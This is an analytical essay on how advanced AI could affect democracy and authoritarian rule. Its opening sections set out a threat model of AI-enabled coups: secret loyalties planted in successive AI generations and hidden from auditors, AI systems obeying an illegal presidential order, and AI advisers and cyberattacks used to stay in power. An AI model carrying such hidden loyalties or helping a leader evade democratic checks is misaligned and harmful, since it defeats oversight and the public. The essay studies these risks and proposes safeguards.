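
### Three ways AI could help a small group

A deliberate seizure of power could end democracy faster. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but almost none in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways AI much more capable than today's could remove this protection.

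One way a leader could escape democratic checks is to replace people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Militaries and governments would probably try to make their systems obey the law, but the law is often unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis. A president could also argue that military robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. If developers trained the robots to obey both him and the law, without specifying which comes first, the robots might follow an illegal order. He would not need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units stayed out of it.

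The head of an AI company could also order obedient systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, including those the army eventually bought. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought describes these deceptions as basic and easy to discover. Detection methods should improve, but an auditor with weaker AI than the company, or without access to its training data, could miss a sophisticated hidden loyalty. A democracy that leaves AI to private companies may be more vulnerable to this than a party state that watches its executives closely, although the party's own officials could attempt the same thing.

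The last danger is exclusive access to the best systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei expects, those months could give them an enormous lead. Companies and governments would have good reasons to restrict systems that can design weapons or break into networks, but their leaders might exempt themselves. A president with sole access to an AI that is superhuman at strategy could ask it how to get AI systems loyal to the president into the army, so each of these dangers makes the others worse.

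### How a president could stay after losing

In Forethought's example of an executive coup, the ruling party first wins landslides with AI-designed campaigns. A less popular president might combine steps from several of its scenarios to stay in office without winning the vote:

1. During a confrontation with a rival power, the president brings the leading AI projects into one government agency. Only a few senior officials, including him, can use its best systems.
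2. He replaces many civil servants with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal checks for legality. The press objects and some officials resign, but the courts allow it. Some of the systems go to the bodies that run elections.
3. The government searches the records of its opponents for offences. Most governments have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour removes that limit. Every charge may be accurate, but prosecutors leave the president's allies alone.
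4. The army hurriedly replaces some of its soldiers with robots, whose developers have not settled what they should do if the president and the courts disagree.
5. The president loses the election. His AI systems carry out a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign power, and he declares an emergency and refuses to leave. The courts order him out, but his AI advisers produce a plausible legal argument that the order is invalid. The robots obey him, and the remaining soldiers stay in barracks because they think he has already won. Strikes achieve little because AI systems can do much of the strikers' work.

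Nobody has to agree to a coup until the last step. National security or efficiency could justify most of the earlier measures, and a president might adopt them for those reasons and only later see what they made possible. But these measures would take time and much of the process would be public, so his opponents could win an election or a court case before he was ready.

### What could stop him

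Courts, regional governments, rival companies and people willing to disobey could each block part of this plan, whereas the leader of a one-party state would face few such obstacles. But each check depends on conditions that AI could change.

Judges can declare an order illegal, but they need other people to enforce their rulings. Forethought suggests that courts could have a veto over orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. The veto would work only if someone built it into the weapons or gave people outside the president's control a way to switch them off.

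Federalism divides power between national and regional governments. In the United States, the states run elections, so a president cannot falsify a national result by capturing one office. The states' own police could not defeat an automated army, but state officials could publish the true result and refuse to cooperate. To do so, they would need computer systems that the president's agency did not supply and could not hack.

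Rival AI companies could examine one another's systems for hidden loyalties, but they can only detect abuses if their own AI is nearly as good as the leading company's. The army could also buy from several companies. Forethought also thinks contracts could restrict how governments use AI, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Contracts offer less protection against a president who can take over the supplier.

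Refusing illegal orders protects a democracy only while enough people hold the posts where refusal matters. Developers could train AI systems to refuse such orders too, and to warn independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. But today's military systems follow instructions, and their human operators are left to judge whether those instructions are legal. Commanders may not want machines that question their orders, and whoever controls the training decides which orders the machines refuse.

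Several imperfect checks can together provide strong protection. If four checks each had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, all four would fail only about 6 per cent of the time. But if courts, states, companies and the army all relied on AI from one supplier, a single hidden loyalty or software flaw could disable all four at once.

The checks would have to work when the president's AI advantage was greatest. People outside his control would then need AI good enough to detect what he was doing, and the power to stop the machines. They would probably have to arrange this in advance, because if his lead grew within months, the next election could come too late. The case for secrecy would also be strongest when his lead was greatest, since the most capable systems would be the most dangerous to release. Forethought proposes sharing such systems with auditors, legislators from all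 major parties and other trusted bodies, without making the most dangerous ones public.

Whether democratic checks would survive depends on how large a lead one group could gain. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) describes several developments that could limit it. Rapid AI progress might stall and let others catch up, competition might give the public better models, and AI might make government more transparent. Existing checks would then be much more likely to hold. They would be least reliable if someone gained the runaway lead that Amodei fears, which is also when it would matter most which government was ahead.

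How a democracy pursues its lead in AI could therefore affect how democratic it remains. Some Americans want a single national AI project, like the Manhattan Project. Forethought thinks this could improve security and reduce the pressure to race, but would leave fewer independent developers able to check the government. A democracy could beat an authoritarian rival this way but lose some of the protections that made its victory seem preferable.

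## What cross-country statistics show

Selectorate theory and Olson's account of bandits and majorities both predict that elected governments will treat their own people better than dictators do, but predict little benefit for foreigners. Comparisons of large numbers of countries broadly agree with this. Full democracies hardly ever murder their own citizens in large numbers, and democracy seems to make countries somewhat richer. In war, however, democracies have treated enemy civilians no better than dictatorships have.

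### Killing and repression at home

The biggest difference is in mass killing. Rummel, an American political scientist, argued in *Democracy, Power, And Democide* that rulers kill more people when they are less constrained and less accountable to the public. He used "democide" to mean genocide, massacres, extrajudicial executions and similar killings, and counted nearly 170 million victims between 1900 and 1987. By his figures, totalitarian governments killed about 138 million of them, authoritarian governments 29 million and democracies 2 million.

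Rummel collected published estimates for each government and chose a figure between the lowest and the highest. His critics object that many of these estimates were guesses or came from partisan sources, so a figure chosen between them is unreliable too. Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for Tito's Yugoslavia in 2004 and thought they were much too high. Historians who have used the Soviet archives also give far lower totals than Rummel's 62 million for the Soviet Union. But even if he overstated the Soviet figure fourfold, totalitarian governments would still have killed more than 90 million people, about 45 times as many as democracies.

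Three governments (the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany) account for about 70 per cent of the killings in R. J. Rummel's count of people killed by governments. His count is therefore good evidence of the worst that authoritarian rule can do, but poor evidence of what it usually does. Most of the victims he attributed to democracies were foreigners, many of them killed by the bombing of cities. He first counted fewer than a million deaths under colonial rule and later added 50 million, and several of the colonial powers had elected parliaments at home. His figures therefore favour democracy much more clearly on killing at home than on killing abroad.

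*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* (Harff, 2003) compares countries already in crisis, using 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Of these, 35 led to genocide or to "politicide", the mass murder of political opponents. In a logistic regression that held the other measured factors constant, autocracies had 3.5 times the odds of genocide or politicide that partial or full democracies had.

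In a country with none of the study's other five risk factors, autocracy raised the probability of mass murder from about 3 to about 9 per cent. If the country had been through a lot of upheaval and traded little with the world, autocracy raised it from 11 to 30 per cent. The margins of error on these last two figures are wide, running from 4 to 27 per cent for the first and from 16 to 50 per cent for the second.

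This is an underestimate for full democracies for two reasons. Harff controlled for whether the rulers had an ideology that justified persecuting or eliminating some group, and such ideologies were twice as common in autocracies. Full democracies also rarely have crises of this kind, so she puts their risk at almost zero. Partial democracies, however, collapse more often than autocracies do, especially if they are poor, and this could cancel out much of the advantage they have once a crisis begins.

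There are exceptions. Sri Lanka's elected government used death squads to destroy a Marxist movement in 1989. Harff notes that Australia and the United States had democratic institutions for white people in the nineteenth century while they destroyed indigenous peoples.

Her model is less reliable as a forecast. It classified 74 per cent of cases correctly, but these were the cases she had used to build it, and she had tried many alternatives first. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned*, reassessed it with more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment. He also questioned two of its warning signs, an earlier genocide and a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, but not regime type.

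Most repression falls far short of genocide. In *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, Davenport studied 137 countries from 1976 to 1996. Democracy generally reduced both killing and political restrictions, but transitions to democracy tended to increase both. In *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, Davenport and Armstrong (2004) looked at the same years using methods that do not assume each step towards democracy has the same effect. They found that more democracy made no difference to human rights violations until a country scored about 8 on the Polity scale of democracy, where 10 is the highest, and that violations fell above that score.

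Others have found "more murder in the middle": governments that mix democratic and autocratic institutions repress the most. *When do democracies repress less* (2021) contrasts this with the threshold view. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements, since the political scientist James Vreeland pointed out in 2008 that Polity can give a country a middling score partly because its politics are violent. On both views, countries see little or no reduction in repression until they are fully democratic.

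If the protection comes mainly from the highest levels of democracy, a country could lose much of it while still holding free elections, so backsliding may be more worrying than a modest fall in a democracy index suggests. The comparison also depends on the type of autocracy. According to Møller and Skaaning, the only firm expectation in the research on autocracies is that single-party states generally repress less than the others. China is a single-party state, so the average for autocracies may overstate its repression, although Xi Jinping has moved it towards personalist rule.

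### Famine, growth and health

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Famines are usually fairly cheap to prevent, and a government that faces elections and a free press has strong reasons to prevent them. India has had no major famine since independence, whereas China's famine of 1958–61 killed tens of millions of people while officials sent their superiors false reports of good harvests.

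Sen's claim is about famine, which is rare and visible. Democracies have a much weaker record on chronic hunger, which attracts less attention. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more deaths every eight years than China's famine had. The word "functioning" is also open to interpretation. Malawi held competitive elections and still had a famine in 2002, but a defender of the claim can say that its democracy was not functioning. Sen's explanation also applies only to people who can vote. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed millions of people ruled by democratic Britain, whose government they could not vote out.

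There is a more precise estimate for economic growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's output per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. In a 2018 ProMarket article, they said that their data tracked countries from 1960 to 2010 and that the long run meant roughly 30 years.

Dictatorships often collapse during recessions, so a new democracy looks poor for several years for reasons unrelated to democracy. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore give the wrong answer. To avoid this, Acemoglu and his co-authors compared each country with its own past and allowed for the path of its economy before democratization. Two other methods gave similar results. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, become a little richer after 10 to 15,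 and are about 20 per cent richer after 25.

Spread over 25 to 30 years, democracy's 20 per cent advantage is an extra 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. This is valuable but small compared with the differences among autocracies. China's income per person has grown more than tenfold since Deng's reforms, under a party that never gave up power. Democracy's true advantage could be larger than 20 per cent, however, because autocracies may exaggerate their growth. The economist Luis Martínez compared official figures with satellite measurements of light at night and concluded in 2022 that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent.

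Results for health are mixed. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues studied 170 countries from 1980 to 2016 (*The Lancet*, 2019) and found that life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, rose by an average of 3 per cent in the ten years after a country became democratic. The benefits were clearest for heart disease, road injuries and other causes of death that attract little foreign aid. The evidence is weaker for small children. In *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), Michael Ross found that earlier studies had left out many autocracies with good health records because their data were missing. Once he included them and allowed for lasting differences between countries, democracy had little or no effect on infant and child deaths.

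These benefits might not carry over to a world with advanced AI. Acemoglu thinks democracies grow faster partly because they tax more and invest more in people. That investment would matter less to growth if machines did most of the work, so the 20 per cent estimate might no longer apply.

### Conduct towards foreigners

Democracies hardly ever fight one another. In *Power Kills* (1997), Rummel counted 353 pairs of countries that fought wars against each other between 1816 and 1991. Of these pairs, 155 consisted of a democracy and a non-democracy, 198 consisted of two non-democracies, and none consisted of two democracies. Political scientists call this pattern the democratic peace, and many regard it as one of the best-supported findings in their field.

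David Spiro objected in 1994 that the absence of wars between democracies was less impressive than it looked. Both wars and democracies were rare for most of that period, so chance alone would have produced few such wars. Others attribute the peace to the Cold War, when most democracies were allies against the Soviet Union. But the number of democracies has grown a great deal since then, and they have still not gone to war with each other.

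The democratic peace does little to protect people under other kinds of government, which democracies have often fought. V-Dem estimates that 74 per cent of the world's population lives in autocracies. Even if a democracy that won the AI race left every other democracy alone, that would reassure only about a quarter of humanity. The evidence for the democratic peace also comes from states that could hurt each other. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might get what it wanted from a weaker democracy without a war.

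Studies of how states treat civilians in war are more relevant to how a dominant power might treat foreigners. *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that regime type explained which states deliberately killed enemy civilians. Signing the treaties that protect civilians made no difference either, even for democracies. The killing was worst in wars of attrition, counterinsurgency campaigns, long wars and wars for ambitious aims.

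In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) and earlier articles, Alexander Downes concluded that democracies were somewhat more likely than autocracies to attack civilians in long and costly wars. He argued that states attack civilians when they grow desperate to win or to save their own soldiers' lives, or when they want to take land and remove the people living on it. Elected leaders have to answer to voters for defeats and dead soldiers, and bombing or starving the enemy's population may seem a way to avoid both.

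Selectorate theory predicts this, since elected leaders may protect their voters at the expense of people who have no say in who governs. Automated armies could weaken this motive for attacking civilians because they would put fewer of the democracy's own soldiers at risk. They would also remove one of voters' main reasons for opposing a war.

These studies give no support to the common assumption that a government that treats its own people well will also treat foreigners well. But they do not establish that a democratic winner would be just as dangerous to foreigners as an authoritarian one, because they cover only conduct in wars that had already begun. A dominant power would also decide whom to attack, how to govern conquered people and what to do when nobody was resisting. Journalists, courts and opposition parties may restrain a democracy more in peacetime than in a desperate war.

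### How often governments change type

How much it matters whether a democracy or an authoritarian state leads in AI depends on how long the leader would keep its form of government. Nord and colleagues count a country as changing when small yearly movements in its score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1. By this measure, 44 countries were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025 and 18 were becoming more democratic.

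Twenty-eight of the 44 declining countries were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54 per cent) have since become autocracies. Eight of the 13 that are still democracies appeared on the list only in the past two years, so their declines may continue. Ten of the 18 improving countries began as autocracies, and seven of them are now democracies.

The figures of 54 and 70 per cent leave out countries where nothing has changed, so they are not the chances that a given democracy will fail or a given autocracy will become free. They also leave out episodes that have ended, such as those in South Korea, whose democracy survived its president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024, and in Russia and Türkiye, which settled into stable autocracy.

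The same report's figures allow a rough estimate of how often democracies fail and autocracies democratise. It cites 105 episodes of decline in the past 25 years, or about four a year. If 64 per cent of them began in democracies, as in the current list, and 54 per cent of those ended in autocracy, one or two democracies failed each year. With about 90 democracies, the average risk of failure was about 1.5 per cent a year. The report also cites 149 episodes of democratisation between 1970 and 2024. If 70 per cent of them succeeded and there were about 100 autocracies at any time, an autocracy had about a 2 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year.

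At those rates, a democracy would have roughly an even chance of failing within 50 years, and an autocracy would have nearly a two-in-three chance of becoming democratic. This arithmetic is crude, because the 70 per cent comes from only ten countries and the rate for autocracies depends heavily on the period around the end of the Cold War. Democratisation has since become rarer, and the number of democracies has fallen from 95 in 2016 to 87.

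Averages across countries also describe the leading AI powers poorly. The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, and single-party states tend to last longer than military or personalist ones. Rich democracies have usually been much less likely to collapse than poor ones. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975 had ever fallen. Hungary has since become an exception. It was a liberal democracy in 2010, but since 2018 V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy, a state whose multiparty elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic.

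The United States is near the upper edge of V-Dem's "electoral democracy" category, so within the margin of error it could still be a liberal democracy. Its decline has mostly affected the checks on the president. V-Dem's measure of how far Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025 and is at its lowest in more than 100 years, while the measures of elections have stayed stable. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall in their Liberal Democracy Index score than the United States, five of them through military coups and one when its president seized extra powers.

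Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, show much less decline around the world than expert ratings like V-Dem's. *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026) reports that critics on the right attack V-Dem for taking money from George Soros's foundation, and that its many other funders include the World Bank and the European Commission. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, reported a similar American decline in September, according to Common Dreams' *Report Finds Global Deterioration in Democracy* (2026). This confirmation is only partly independent, because International IDEA builds its indices largely from V-Dem's data.

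Such declines can reverse. Stelter reports that, in V-Dem's studies, countries that turned back from autocracy often got their chance through elections, and the first round of elections was often decisive. For the United States, that would be the congressional elections of November 2026. Five of the ten countries now recovering from a decline never stopped being democracies. So 54 per cent probably overestimates the risk that American democracy will fail, but the near-zero risk that researchers once attributed to rich democracies now looks too low.

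### What the statistics cannot settle

Democracies are on average richer than autocracies, and wealth itself reduces crises, hunger and early death. Comparing a country with its own past, as Acemoglu and his co-authors did, removes the influence of any trait of the country that stays the same, but not of everything that changes at the same time as the regime. A new democracy may also have a new generation of leaders, a peace agreement and better access to foreign markets.

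Averages also hide how much autocracies differ. Singapore and North Korea are both autocracies by V-Dem's measure, yet the gap between them in income, health and personal safety is far larger than any average effect of democracy in these studies. Individual leaders also matter a great deal, as the fall in killing after Stalin and Mao shows. An average is therefore an unreliable way to predict how one party will behave in a given decade.

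Statistics are even less useful for judging superpowers. There have been only two or three since 1945, too few for a regression to separate the effect of regime type from the effects of wealth, geography, ideology and enemies. Most countries in the samples could not have dominated the world whatever their rulers wanted, so their restraint abroad may have been due to weakness.

No government in any of these samples had advanced AI, and the democratic advantage might shrink if rulers no longer needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Past rates of regime change are especially likely to stop holding. If AI could stop rebellions and solve the problem of succession, a 2 per cent yearly chance of democratisation might fall almost to zero.

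The finding most likely to hold up is that full democracies almost never commit mass murder against their own citizens. The difference between them and other governments is too large for errors in the death counts to explain, and Harff still found that autocracy raised the risk after allowing for trade, ideology and past upheaval. The finding also concerns the kind of harm that would matter most if whoever won control of advanced AI ruled for a long time. Its main weakness is that it describes governments that voters could remove, and voters might lose that power over a democratic government that won control of advanced AI.

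The growth estimate is good evidence about ordinary economies, but the effect is too small to matter much when comparing possible futures with advanced AI. Peace among democracies is a robust pattern, though it may depend on power being roughly balanced, which a country that won the race for advanced AI would upset. The statistics show no reliable democratic advantage in the treatment of foreigners whom this peace does not protect. Whether the United States or China won, more than 80 per cent of the world's people would be foreigners to the winner.

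## Field studies of AI in authoritarian states

Police forces have used AI for about a decade, mainly to recognise faces and search large collections of personal data. These systems are simpler than the AI that might make authoritarian rule permanent, which nobody has built yet. Much of the best evidence on how useful the existing systems are to rulers comes from China, where government agencies publish records of many of their purchases.

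### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI and autocratic rule strengthen each other. They compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. From these records, they picked out the contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of facial recognition software.

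The economists first tested whether unrest led to purchases by comparing each prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases of facial recognition AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

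Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the police purchases. A local boom, for example, might bring strikes as well as bigger police budgets. The economists therefore looked only at unrest that the weather helped to explain, since there is no obvious reason for a thunderstorm to affect police purchases three months later. An algorithm chose the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The estimated effect on purchases was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, this method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was only 0.24, so the study is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size.

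The second step was to test whether the AI reduced unrest. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. The economists instead compared how much unrest rose in places with different amounts of AI when the weather favoured protest. A one standard deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of AI, but by only 0.69, about a quarter less, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras without AI had no clear effect.

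AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made little difference to unrest, which suggests that the police systems themselves mattered, rather than just the competence of the prefectures that bought more AI. This doesn't settle the question, because the police chose where to buy AI, and a prefecture that bought it might also have recruited more informers. The estimate is also imprecise. Two of its four versions are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the other two only at 10 per cent.

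Censorship could also distort the results if better technology helped police keep protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

Police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is some evidence for the theory that AI lets a ruler repress people with fewer enforcers. But the police still needed officers to make arrests, and those officers could refuse to make them.

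### What the suppliers gained

The other half of the study concerns the companies. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

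Winning any government contract might have helped, so the economists also compared these firms with others that had won contracts from non-police agencies in equally troubled places. The police suppliers still produced about 10 more products in the simplest comparison. When the economists adjusted for firm size and contract size, the advantage fell to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. This may adjust for too much, since a bigger contract is one way police demand helps a firm.

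Police suppliers probably also benefit from access to police data. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people. Suppliers were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase given that only about 1 per cent of firms with such contracts exported.

The economists use "AI-tocracy" to describe a state in which government spending on repression funds innovation and innovation strengthens the ruler. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. They also point out that democracies support innovation in similar ways, as when American military research led to the internet.

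The finding undermines the hope that a state would fall behind in AI simply because it is authoritarian, but may not apply to the most capable current systems. Facial recognition improves with large collections of face photos, which police have. Language models learn mainly from text and need enormous computing power, so a police contract would help their developers much less.

### Flagging people in Xinjiang

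Surveillance had much harsher consequences in Xinjiang, where the government subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combined information about residents and picked out those it rated as suspicious. In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the police app that connects to the platform. The Berlin security firm Cure53 helped it reverse engineer the app, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*.

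Officers used the app to enter details such as a person's height, blood type, car and religious habits. The wider system added records from checkpoints, cameras and phones. The app prompted officers to investigate people for legal behaviour, such as seldom using their front door, using too much electricity, giving up their smartphone or having certain foreign messaging apps. An officer would then question the person, inspect their phone and report back through the app. Some of the people flagged this way ended up in political education camps.

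The system was less sophisticated than the term "predictive policing" suggests. Many of the rules that Human Rights Watch found were simple conditions, such as flagging a driver for investigation if the car was registered to somebody else. No evidence has emerged that the flags predicted violence.

Leaked government files show how the flags could lead to mass detention. *About the China Cables Investigation*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that in one week of June 2017 the authorities sent 15,683 people in southern Xinjiang to "education and training", the official term for the camps. The leaked bulletin lists 24,412 people as suspicious that week, so nearly two-thirds of them went to the camps. Another 706 went into criminal detention.

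The Chinese government called the files "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the centres provided vocational education, according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019). But linguists and other experts verified the files for ICIJ. James Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating classified Chinese documents, said they matched every official template he had seen. They are also consistent with the app's code, which Human Rights Watch obtained separately.

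It is hard to tell how much of this repression required AI. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised about 90,000 police and security jobs in the year from August 2016, so the technology came with a big increase in staff. Stalin's police filled camps without computers. The IJOP seems to have made it practical to check almost everyone and to give officers a steady supply of names. The system did not need to be accurate, because the government was willing to detain people on such weak grounds.

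### Who buys surveillance AI

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports evidence of AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. His index includes 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Wealth probably explains much of the difference. The index records whether a government has the technology, not how the government uses it, so cameras that manage traffic may count the same as cameras that track dissidents. Security agencies in democracies have also abused surveillance, but the index does not measure how often.

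Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, started from Feldstein's sources and searched company announcements and news reports for more. They found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57, though their numbers of sales were closer, at 238 and 211.

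According to the paper's summary, autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI. This claim is relative to imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. Strong democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18 purchases each, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged between 8 and 9. After allowing for the size of each economy and its distance from the seller, all three groups were about equally likely to buy surveillance AI from any given country.

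The difference between sellers is much clearer. After the same adjustments, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. American sales had no such bias. Three of the 23 American firms had restricted these sales, but the pattern was similar before the first restriction.

When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the probability that it bought Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Unrest did not have this effect in strong democracies, or on purchases from the United States. The autocracies and weak democracies often bought Chinese weapons at the same time, which makes it less likely that they wanted the AI only for traffic or ordinary crime.

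Their elections became less fair over the same period, but this does not show that Chinese technology was responsible. Beraja and colleagues think both changes may have resulted from a government's decision to tighten control. They found a similar but less certain decline where such governments bought American systems during unrest. They also report that 1 of the 21 countries that bought a lot from China during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. If purchases made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

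Which country leads in AI also matters to people elsewhere. The studies of wartime killing found no democratic advantage in how states treat foreigners, but China's surveillance exports do seem to go disproportionately to governments that might use them against their own people. If Chinese companies led in much more capable AI, other dictators would probably find that AI easier to get. Democracies differ from China in degree here, since companies in Israel, which holds competitive elections, have sold phone-hacking software to many authoritarian governments.

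### Do these tools keep rulers in power?

*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, looked at government survival more directly than studies of protests in Chinese prefectures, where fewer protests need not mean that a government lasts longer. It used V-Dem's expert ratings of digital repression, which includes censorship, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had used significantly more digital repression on average, and governments that used more of it also faced a lower risk of protest.

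This evidence is weaker than that in *AI-tocracy* because it has no equivalent to the variation in weather that paper used to separate cause from coincidence. Rich, well-organised dictatorships can afford better technology, but they would probably last longer than others even without it. Most of the repression in these data also involved no AI.

More worryingly, they also found that governments that increased digital repression tended to torture and kill more of their opponents, so better surveillance does not necessarily replace violence. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu found that digital surveillance led local governments in China to arrest more political activists and spend more on security while providing fewer public goods. Selectorate theory would predict much the same result, because a ruler who can single out his opponents needs less support from everyone else.

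### Language models in censorship and policing

Language models could extend surveillance from faces and phone records to the meaning of what people write. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 examples meant to help a language model recognise sensitive content. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers, and discussion of Taiwan. Older censorship software relied heavily on lists of banned words, which writers could avoid with puns and allusions. Those tactics are much less effective against a model that can interpret allusions. The leak did not show who built the system or how well it worked.

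*The Party's AI*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in December 2025, covers AI in Chinese police work, courts and prisons, as well as models for monitoring opinion in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. These models could matter a great deal for minorities, who once had some privacy because too few officials could read their languages. The institute receives money from the Australian and American governments, among others. Much of its evidence comes from official plans and company descriptions, which may exaggerate what the systems can do.

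In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently connected to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and others considered high-risk. In February 2026, it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against critics abroad. The campaign seemed to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so it still relied heavily on people.

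These reports are good evidence that officials want to use language models for repression. *AI-tocracy* measured the effect of facial recognition on dissent, but none of these reports does so for language models.

### Where the systems fall short

Some of China's surveillance has been less impressive than it looked. In 2018 The New York Times described a crossing in Xiangyang where a large screen displayed the faces of jaywalkers. The pictures appeared several days late because employees were matching them to names by hand. Such a display may still deter people who believe it works, but the deterrent could fade once they learn otherwise.

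Officials may also resist systems that expose their own conduct. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that Zero Trust, an experimental system for detecting corruption, had caught more than 8,700 Chinese officials, and that several local governments had switched it off. A dictator may want AI to watch everyone, but he depends on officials to supply the data, and they may want to hide their own misconduct.

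Automation can sometimes prevent local officials from hiding problems. Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied Chinese air pollution stations that replaced local reporting with automatic monitors. They found in 2022 that recorded levels of one pollutant immediately rose by about 35 per cent, apparently because local officials had been hiding much of the pollution. Political loyalty is much harder to measure than air pollution, however. Eddie Yang, a political scientist, argues that repression degrades the data that AI needs, because frightened people stop expressing what they think. The system then has few examples of real dissent to learn from, and may fail in a crisis when people suddenly speak out.

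In November 2022, a fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed pandemic restrictions for trapping the victims. Residents of Urumqi marched, although they lived in one of the most closely watched places in the world. Protests then spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some people called for Xi Jinping to resign. The government dropped most of the restrictions in early December. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the restrictions were also failing to contain the virus.

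Surveillance did not prevent the largest wave of street protest in China for decades. It seems to have been more useful afterwards, when police used phone location data and cameras to find participants, and the demonstrations soon stopped. This is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, which found a partial reduction in local unrest using data that ended in 2020. Police can more easily contain a dispute in one town than a grievance that people share across the whole country.

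### How far the results apply to more capable AI

These studies are most useful as evidence of what authoritarian governments want. These governments bought surveillance AI soon after it became available and bought more when people protested, and in Xinjiang the Chinese government used it against a whole population. It is reasonable to expect them to use better systems for the same purposes.

The size of the effect is much harder to extrapolate. Police can use facial recognition to find someone, but people must still interpret the information and act on it. A far more capable system could do much of that work itself, so the reduction of a quarter in *AI-tocracy* could seriously understate its effect. More capable AI would probably also remove many of the weaknesses of current systems, such as crude rules and matching by hand. Officials would still have reason to feed it false information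 or switch it off.

Protest is also less of a danger to most dictators than a coup. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, and popular uprisings removed only 32. No field study has yet measured whether AI helps a ruler detect plots among his generals or secure a loyal successor. These abilities would matter more for permanent rule than controlling protest.

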